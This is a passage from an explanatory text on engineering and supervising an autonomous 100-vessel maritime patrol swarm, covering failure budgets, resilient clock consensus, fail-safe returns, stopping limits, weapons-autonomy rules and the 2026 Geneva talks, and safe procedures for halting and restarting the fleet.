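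A vehicle may also be able to meet each limit separately but not all of them together. For example, if a patrol vessel must brake at 0.1 m/s² or harder to avoid the vessel ahead, but the one behind will hit it if it brakes harder than 0.05 m/s², no command satisfies both limits.

Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an aircraft flying away from two radio stations. It could turn or brake hard enough to stay in range of either station alone, but staying in range of both required 0.19 m/s² more acceleration than it had. They then simulated four aircraft flying to a ship while keeping apart and staying in radio range. In all 20 runs of the difficult version, an ordinary barrier controller ran out of permissible commands before any aircraft had broken a distance limit.

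A modified controller checked half a second ahead and changed course slightly when the aircraft were about to lose their freedom to manoeuvre. It completed all 20 runs. It never intervened in an easier task, where both controllers succeeded every time. The simulation had no wind and a stationary ship, so the result shows that an early warning can work but not how much warning a patrol in rough water would need. Designers should also decide in advance which rule gives way when no command satisfies them all. In the patrol, a vessel should leave its assigned area if that is the only way to avoid hitting another ship.

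### Agreeing on a value when one vessel is wrong

Vessels that set their clocks from one another need protection against a faulty clock. Suppose five vessels exchange their times. Four of the clocks have errors of −2, −1, 1 and 2 seconds, and the fifth is broken and runs 600 seconds fast. If every vessel adopts the plain average, all five clocks will be 120 seconds fast.

In resilient consensus, each vessel discards extreme values before averaging. To tolerate up to *F* faulty neighbours, it removes up to *F* of the highest values above its own and up to *F* of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. With *F* = 1, the vessel at −2 drops the 600 and averages −2, −1, 1 and 2, which gives 0. The other three healthy vessels drop both the 600 and the −2, and each gets 0.67. After one round, the largest difference between healthy clocks has fallen from 4 seconds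 to 0.67 seconds.

*r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) emphasises the advantage that no vessel has to work out which clock is broken. The healthy vessels' values always stay within the range of their starting values. A subtler fault, such as a clock that is always 1.9 seconds fast, can pull the result towards the edge of that range but not beyond it. The method cannot help if all the clocks are wrong in the same direction, because the vessels then agree on the wrong time.

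The network also needs enough links between groups of vehicles. It is *r*-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a vehicle with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that a (2*F* + 1)-robust network guarantees agreement if no healthy vehicle has more than *F* faulty neighbours, so 3-robustness is enough if each healthy vehicle has at most one.

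Five vessels that all hear one another meet this condition. A line in which each vessel hears only its immediate neighbours fails it, because a vessel whose clock lies between its two neighbours' clocks discards both values and never changes its own. The line becomes 3-robust if each vessel hears three others in each direction, which requires a radio range of 1.5 kilometres when vessels are 500 metres apart. It could then tolerate up to 15 faulty clocks if they were at least seven places apart, but the guarantee would fail if two neighbouring clocks were faulty.

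The arrangement of links matters as well as their number. Suppose there are two groups of 50 vessels, and each vessel is linked to every other vessel in its own group and to one partner in the other group. If all the clocks in one group read four seconds ahead of the other's, each vessel receives one unusual value and discards it, so the groups never agree, even though no clock is faulty. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) describes networks that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, showed that vehicles need fewer direct links if they relay values from farther away. Relaying would give the patrol more radio traffic and older information.

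### When every vehicle takes the same fail-safe action

Engineers often choose a fail-safe action by considering one vehicle, but a shared cause can trigger it in all of them at once. Suppose the patrol's harbour lies 50 kilometres from the middle of the line, at right angles to it, so the vessels at the ends have 56 kilometres to travel. If the satellite link fails and all 100 vessels head home at 10 knots, they arrive within 19 minutes of one another. If the harbour entrance can admit only one vessel every two minutes, it would take more than three hours for them all to enter.

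Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, proposed a design for search-and-rescue drones that deals with simultaneous return. "Fail-operational" means that the swarm continues its mission after a fault. Each aircraft carries a safety monitor on separate hardware from the computer that plans with the rest of the swarm. The monitor rates navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed, and enforces a response:

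- If a motor misbehaves or the battery runs low, it limits the aircraft's speed.
- If satellite positioning becomes too poor, it orders a landing.
- If messages from the swarm stop for too long, it orders a return to base.

The monitor also passes its ratings to the swarm's planning software. An aircraft with a weak motor can no longer fly agile manoeuvres, but it can still relay radio messages while its neighbours search its area. In case all the aircraft return at the same time, each has an altitude corridor assigned in advance by its identification number. They don't need to agree on corridors by radio, so this works even if the radios have failed.

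However, the corridors for a hundred aircraft, spaced 10 metres apart vertically, would take up 990 metres of height, and the aircraft assigned the highest ones would need the most energy when their batteries might already be low. The aircraft would still have to descend to the same base. The rule for poor satellite positioning includes no similar measure, so widespread jamming could make the whole swarm land wherever it was.

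Giacomossi and colleagues tested the design by analysis alone, without building the hardware, formally verifying the software or flying anything. They matched each hazard to a safeguard, worked through a scenario in which one motor lost 40% of its thrust, and calculated reliability with a Markov model, which gives the rates at which an aircraft moves between working, degraded and crashed states. The scenario did not include a simultaneous return.

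Their reliability target is fewer than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million flight hours. If the flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor's own hardware fails undetected once in 100 million hours, the monitor must catch a share *C* of computer failures that satisfies

10⁻⁴(1 − *C*) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

so *C* must exceed 0.9991. The monitor can miss at most nine failures in 10,000, and only extensive tests with deliberate faults could establish that. The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently, which a shared power supply or clock signal could undermine.

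The model leaves out the possibility of a second failure during the flight home, which the paper puts at no more than 1.7 in 100,000. The paper describes this chance as below the target, but it is more than 100 times the target. Leaving it out is still reasonable, because a second failure matters only after a first, and both together would occur about 1.7 times in a billion flight hours.

The extra hardware limits the design to aircraft of more than about 10 kilograms, which rules out the small drones that make large swarms affordable. Boats could carry it easily, but they cannot use altitude to stay apart, so the patrol would need pre-assigned arrival times or waiting areas. The last vessel in the queue would have to keep enough fuel for about three extra hours at sea.

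## Approving, supervising and halting a mission

The officer who decides whether the patrol may sail probably didn't design it and must rely on a few pages of documentation. Those pages should state the operating envelope, the failure budget and the evidence from trials and simulations, including the runs that went badly. They should also list the assumptions that nobody has checked and the numerical limits at which the crew must stop the patrol. The officer should fix these limits before departure, because a crew under pressure can find reasons to ignore a vague one. The Docklands crew, for example, launched despite the pilot's fears.

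### A completed judgement for the patrol

Suppose one trial ran eight vessels for 72 hours and another ran 100 vessels for 24 hours. The longer trial confirmed the low batteries at hour 54 and the clock fault at hour 60. The officer's page might then read as follows.

| Item | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Request | 100 unarmed vessels, 500 metres apart, for 72 hours |
| Decision | Refuse 72 hours. Allow 24 hours, at least 6 kilometres from the ferry lane |
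| Reasons for refusal | Low batteries raise the branching ratio from 0.4 to 1.2 at hour 54. Clock differences make vessels discard good reports from hour 60. No trial ran 100 vessels for more than 24 hours |
| Operating envelope | 24 hours, waves under 2 metres, jamming for up to six hours |
| Budget for swarm failure | 10 missions in 10,000 |
| Estimated risk | About 3 in 10,000 for 24 hours; up to about 500 in 10,000 for 72 hours |
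| Unresolved assumptions | Shared causes account for 10% of failures, and each shared event sinks every vessel |
| Stop the patrol if | It loses four vessels; two neighbours' clocks differ by 2.5 seconds; messages take more than 2 seconds; a vessel's two position sources disagree by 150 metres; or the swarm changes its assignments 15 times in an hour |
| Authority to stop | Anyone on watch, without asking a superior |

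Shared causes contribute 2.4 of the 3 in 10,000, and chains of failures contribute most of the rest. The 72-hour estimate is much higher because of the last 18 hours, in which the expected number of first failures is 0.18. At a branching ratio of 1.2, about 31% of chains keep growing instead of dying out by chance, so roughly one patrol in 20 would have such a chain. If each failure causes the next within minutes, the chain has time to sink 20 vessels.

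The unresolved assumptions justify allowing only 24 hours, not 36. If each shared event sank about a quarter of the fleet instead of all of it, such events would be more frequent, and a 24-hour patrol would use nearly the whole budget. A 36-hour patrol would exceed it, at about 14 in 10,000.

The 6-kilometre margin allows for six hours of drift at half a knot, but it doesn't protect ferries from a runaway vessel, which could travel that far in 20 minutes. The crew also needs a way to warn ferries, and the officer needs a separate, stricter budget for deaths.

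### What the official rules require

Official rules give the officer few numbers. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It aims to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" (roughly, attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack) less likely and less harmful. The directive covers weapon systems, so it would apply to an armed swarm of the same size but does not apply to the unarmed patrol.

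The Department of Defense directive requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt. Testing and training must ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. If an uncrewed vehicle carrying one loses communications, the directive prohibits the weapon from choosing its own targets. Senior officials must generally approve fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

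None of these rules sets a maximum number of hours, a maximum area or an acceptable failure rate. A commander could let an armed swarm operate over a wide area for 72 hours and still comply, provided the tests support it.

The rules may also be changing. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline was in early September, so an officer should check which version is in force. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, from the same Bloomberg investigation, describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, under which AI would start actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

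The command structure may change too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and an internal memo has since set deadlines for firming up the plan, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Five months later, Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that oversees such tests independently of the armed services, reducing its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader). With fewer independent reviewers, the approving officer has more reason to ask for the raw test records as well as a summary.

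British military safety rules are closer to what the patrol needs. Defence Standard 00-056 requires a safety case showing that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, so evidence from eight-hour trials would not by itself support a 72-hour patrol. The Ministry of Defence added a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI call for testing within well-defined uses and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they don't set a failure rate either.

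### The Geneva text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on elements for a possible international instrument. The text is non-binding, and the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

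Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this description could include parts of a network that only supply data. If the unarmed patrol sent ship positions to a missile battery, its vessels might count as components of a weapon and need a legal review. An officer should therefore ask where the patrol's data goes.

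Limits on time and area were in the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists what paragraph 36 contained three days before adoption:

- limits on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements
- a guarantee that only a person can change the mission's parameters
- the ability to deactivate the system

The adopted text still requires human judgement and control and specifies how people exercise them, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In the same transcript, Türkiye put on record its view that paragraph 36D allows a system to act by itself within parameters that a person has already authorised. On that reading, a swarm could plan for three days without further approval.

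States removed the references to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). A failure budget measures both qualities. The remaining text requires that people can understand how such a system will be used and what effects to expect. The day before adoption, the chair explained that he had weakened this wording because actual understanding is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

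*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the convention's members agreed in November to develop an instrument within two years but left open whether it would be binding. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. For now, the officer will have to get numerical limits from the assessor.

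### Measurements that reveal compounding early

By the time the patrol has lost four vessels, the cause may have been growing for hours. Several measurements can reveal it sooner, and some matter most in combination. For example, two neighbours' clocks may differ by two seconds after 24 hours, which leaves a position report only three of the permitted five seconds to arrive. A slightly slow clock and a slightly slow radio channel can then together make a working vessel disappear from its neighbour's map. The stopping limits of 2.5 seconds for clock difference and 2 seconds for message delay total 4.5 seconds, which leaves a margin of half a second even if the patrol reaches both at once.

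The position limit is based on the spacing between vessels. Two neighbours 500 metres apart can each be 150 metres out of place, toward the other, before they reach the 200-metre minimum. Comparing errors across the group also helps identify their cause. An error in only one vessel suggests a faulty sensor, while the same error in all 100 suggests a current or false satellite signals.

Frequent replanning can mean that the swarm is reacting to its own earlier changes. If the trials averaged five changes of assignment an hour and the changes were independent, a healthy patrol would reach 15 in an hour only about once in 4,400 hours. An alarm set at 15 would give false alarms more often than that, because one lost vessel can cause several changes at once. The crew should look for changes that reverse earlier ones, such as two vessels repeatedly swapping places.

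Falling energy reserves are a sign that the branching ratio is rising. A vessel at the end of the line needs about three hours to reach harbour and may wait another three to enter, so it should head home when it has six hours of energy left. If many vessels reach that point sooner than planned, the rest will have less capacity to cover for them.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

A system that is losing stability often takes longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect ecologists call critical slowing down. In the station-keeping equation, a displaced vessel halves its error every ln 2/*k* seconds, where *k* is the correction rate. The halving time is about 7 seconds at *k* = 0.1 per second and about 14 seconds at half that rate, and it grows without limit as *k* approaches zero.

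The crew can detect a fall in *k*, the rate at which a vessel corrects its errors, without deliberately pushing the vessel off course, because wind and waves do that all the time. If the pushes are random, the correlation between two errors *t* seconds apart is e^(−*kt*). When *k* halves from 0.1 to 0.05 per second, the correlation between readings ten seconds apart rises from 0.37 to 0.61, and the variance of the error doubles.

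The effect occurs in real systems. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues grew yeast under increasingly harsh conditions and found that the populations fluctuated more widely and more slowly before they collapsed (*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse*, 2012). Other researchers found similar signs in grid frequency measurements from the minutes before a blackout in the western United States in August 1996. A power grid is a better comparison for a swarm than yeast because its machines also react to one another, but we can't tell from a single blackout how often the same signs appear when no blackout follows.

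Evidence from past collapses can also mislead. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and found that the supposed warning signs were common among the runs that collapsed by chance. A navy that studied only the logs of failed patrols could likewise mistake chance patterns for warning signs, so it needs to compare those logs with the logs of successful patrols.

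Checking many vessels also produces false alarms. With an hour of readings at ten-second intervals, or 360 values, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.05. If the alarm went off at two standard errors above normal, 100 healthy vessels would set off about 55 false alarms in a 24-hour patrol. At four standard errors, they would set off a false alarm on about one patrol in 13, and the alarm would still catch a halved correction rate about five times in six. A slow recovery may also have a harmless cause, such as weed on the propeller.

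The sign can also fail to appear, because recovery from errors does not slow before a timer overflows or a faulty update arrives. It is also easy to miss when a vessel overcorrects. When position fixes are 19 seconds apart, a vessel with *k* = 0.1 multiplies its error by −0.9 at each fix, so it swings from one side of its intended position to the other and recovers slowly. Its successive errors have a correlation close to −1, so an alarm triggered only by rising positive correlation would give no warning before the swings began to grow.

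Slower recovery is therefore a good reason to investigate a vessel or shorten the patrol, but it is not enough by itself to justify halting 100 vessels. For that reason, it is not one of the stopping limits on the officer's page.

### The cost of waiting

If the number of failures doubles every ten minutes, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/10) during a decision that takes *t* minutes. During a 30-minute decision it grows eightfold, so four lost vessels become 32. A 20-minute decision stops the count at 16, just below the threshold for swarm failure.

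The alarm must therefore sound earlier when a decision takes longer. With a 30-minute decision, the crew would have to act at the second loss, because two losses would grow eightfold to 16 in that time. But about one in 12 healthy 24-hour patrols with a branching ratio of 0.4 loses two or more vessels, while only about one in 43 loses four or more. Letting the crew stop the patrol without asking a superior saves ten minutes, which lets them wait until the fourth loss and avoids most of the needless halts.

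The 20 minutes run from the fourth loss until the last vessel stops. They include the 60 seconds of silence before a vessel counts as lost, the time the crew needs to notice and agree, and the time the order takes to reach every vessel. If failures double every two minutes, they multiply by 32 during even a ten-minute response, so only an automatic rule can act in time.

### How many vessels can one person supervise?

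Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined "fan-out" as the number of robots that one person can handle. If a robot can work alone for time *N* and then needs attention for time *I*, the fan-out is

(*N* + *I*)/*I*

If each patrol vessel needs 30 seconds of attention after every ten minutes alone, one person can handle 21 vessels and three people can handle 63. To supervise all 100, they need vessels that can be left alone for longer.

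The formula assumes that requests for attention arrive one at a time, but a shared cause can produce many at once. If a storm makes all 100 vessels need 30 seconds each, three people need about 17 minutes to respond, during which failures that double every ten minutes would more than triple. The average workload in calm weather is therefore a poor guide to whether people can keep up when supervision matters most.

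Commands to the whole group avoid much of this work. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises in which one person directed a swarm of air and ground vehicles by assigning it tactics. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. This is encouraging for the patrol, but the exercises lasted hours and the commander actively directed the swarm, while the patrol's crew will spend most of its time watching for something to go wrong.

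People are bad at watching for rare signals. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that observers missed more of them after the first half hour. Keeping three people on watch for 24 hours therefore takes at least three shifts of three, with short turns at the screen. The display should show the group's limits first and individual vessels only on request, or the crew will search through 100 positions for one that matters.

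### When halting is dangerous

An order to stop can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. A vessel without engine power drifts, and at half a knot it would reach a shoal a kilometre away in just over an hour. A stationary vessel in a ferry lane is an obstacle. Holding position may also use more power than moving on, as happened with the loiter commands at Docklands.

An order that reaches only some vessels is worse. If jamming blocks the halt order for half the line, a vessel that hasn't received it may close on a stopped vessel ahead. At the usual spacing it has time to react, but in a channel where the vessels are 50 metres apart, a vessel that receives the order ten seconds late will already have covered the whole gap.

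The crew can reduce this risk by ordering the vessels to stop at a stated time a minute or two ahead instead of immediately, so that the vessels can pass the order along the line before any of them slows down. This only works if their clocks closely agree. If two neighbours' clocks differ by two seconds, one vessel covers an extra 10 metres before it brakes, which is acceptable even in the channel. If a clock error caused the halt, the crew should order the vessels to slow down gradually instead.

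Each part of the route needs its own halt action, and the vessels must store these actions on board in case they lose contact. In open water, they can hold position under power. In the ferry lane, they should leave by the nearer side before stopping, and in a narrow channel they should keep their order and continue to the far end. The patrol's rule of stopping after an hour without contact needs the same exceptions. A vessel that can't determine its position can't choose reliably between these actions, so it should slow down, show warning lights and use radar to keep clear of others.

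The crew may want to stop an armed swarm from firing while it keeps moving, because vehicles that stop near an opponent are easy targets. The swarm therefore needs separate orders for weapons and movement, and the order to cease fire should not depend on the planning software, which may have failed.

### Restarting the patrol

After a halt, the crew should first look for the cause. They should copy each vessel's logs before restarting its computer, because a restart can erase the evidence. Restarting also resets running times, which can make a fault seem to have disappeared. If a fault takes 20 hours to develop, watching a vessel for an hour after a restart won't show whether the fault is still there. If the crew can't find the cause, the vessels should go home at staggered times, using only the simplest functions they need.

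Once the crew has found and removed the cause, it should check that at least the clocks, positions, maps, software versions and current orders are consistent across the vessels. During the halt, some vessels may have recorded working neighbours as sunk or missed a change of orders. The crew should also cancel every order from before the halt. Otherwise, a vessel could act on an old order to close up as soon as it starts moving.

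The first group to restart should be small enough that losing all of it would not push the swarm to its failure limit of 20 lost vessels. If the patrol has already lost four, it can lose at most 15 more without reaching that limit. The crew should therefore release no more than 15 vessels at first, well away from the others, and keep the remaining 81 stopped. If failures double every ten minutes, one failure can become many within an hour, so an hour without failures is useful evidence against a fast chain of failures, though not against a slow fault.

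The crew then releases the next group and watches it for another hour. Releasing 96 vessels in groups of 15 or fewer takes seven releases, so the last group starts six hours after the first, a quarter of the 24-hour patrol. Parts of the line will go unwatched for much of that time. Each release makes the radio channel busier, so the crew should repeat the message-delay checks each time and stop adding vessels if the delay approaches two seconds. The vessels still waiting can then go home, and the patrol can continue with a shorter line.
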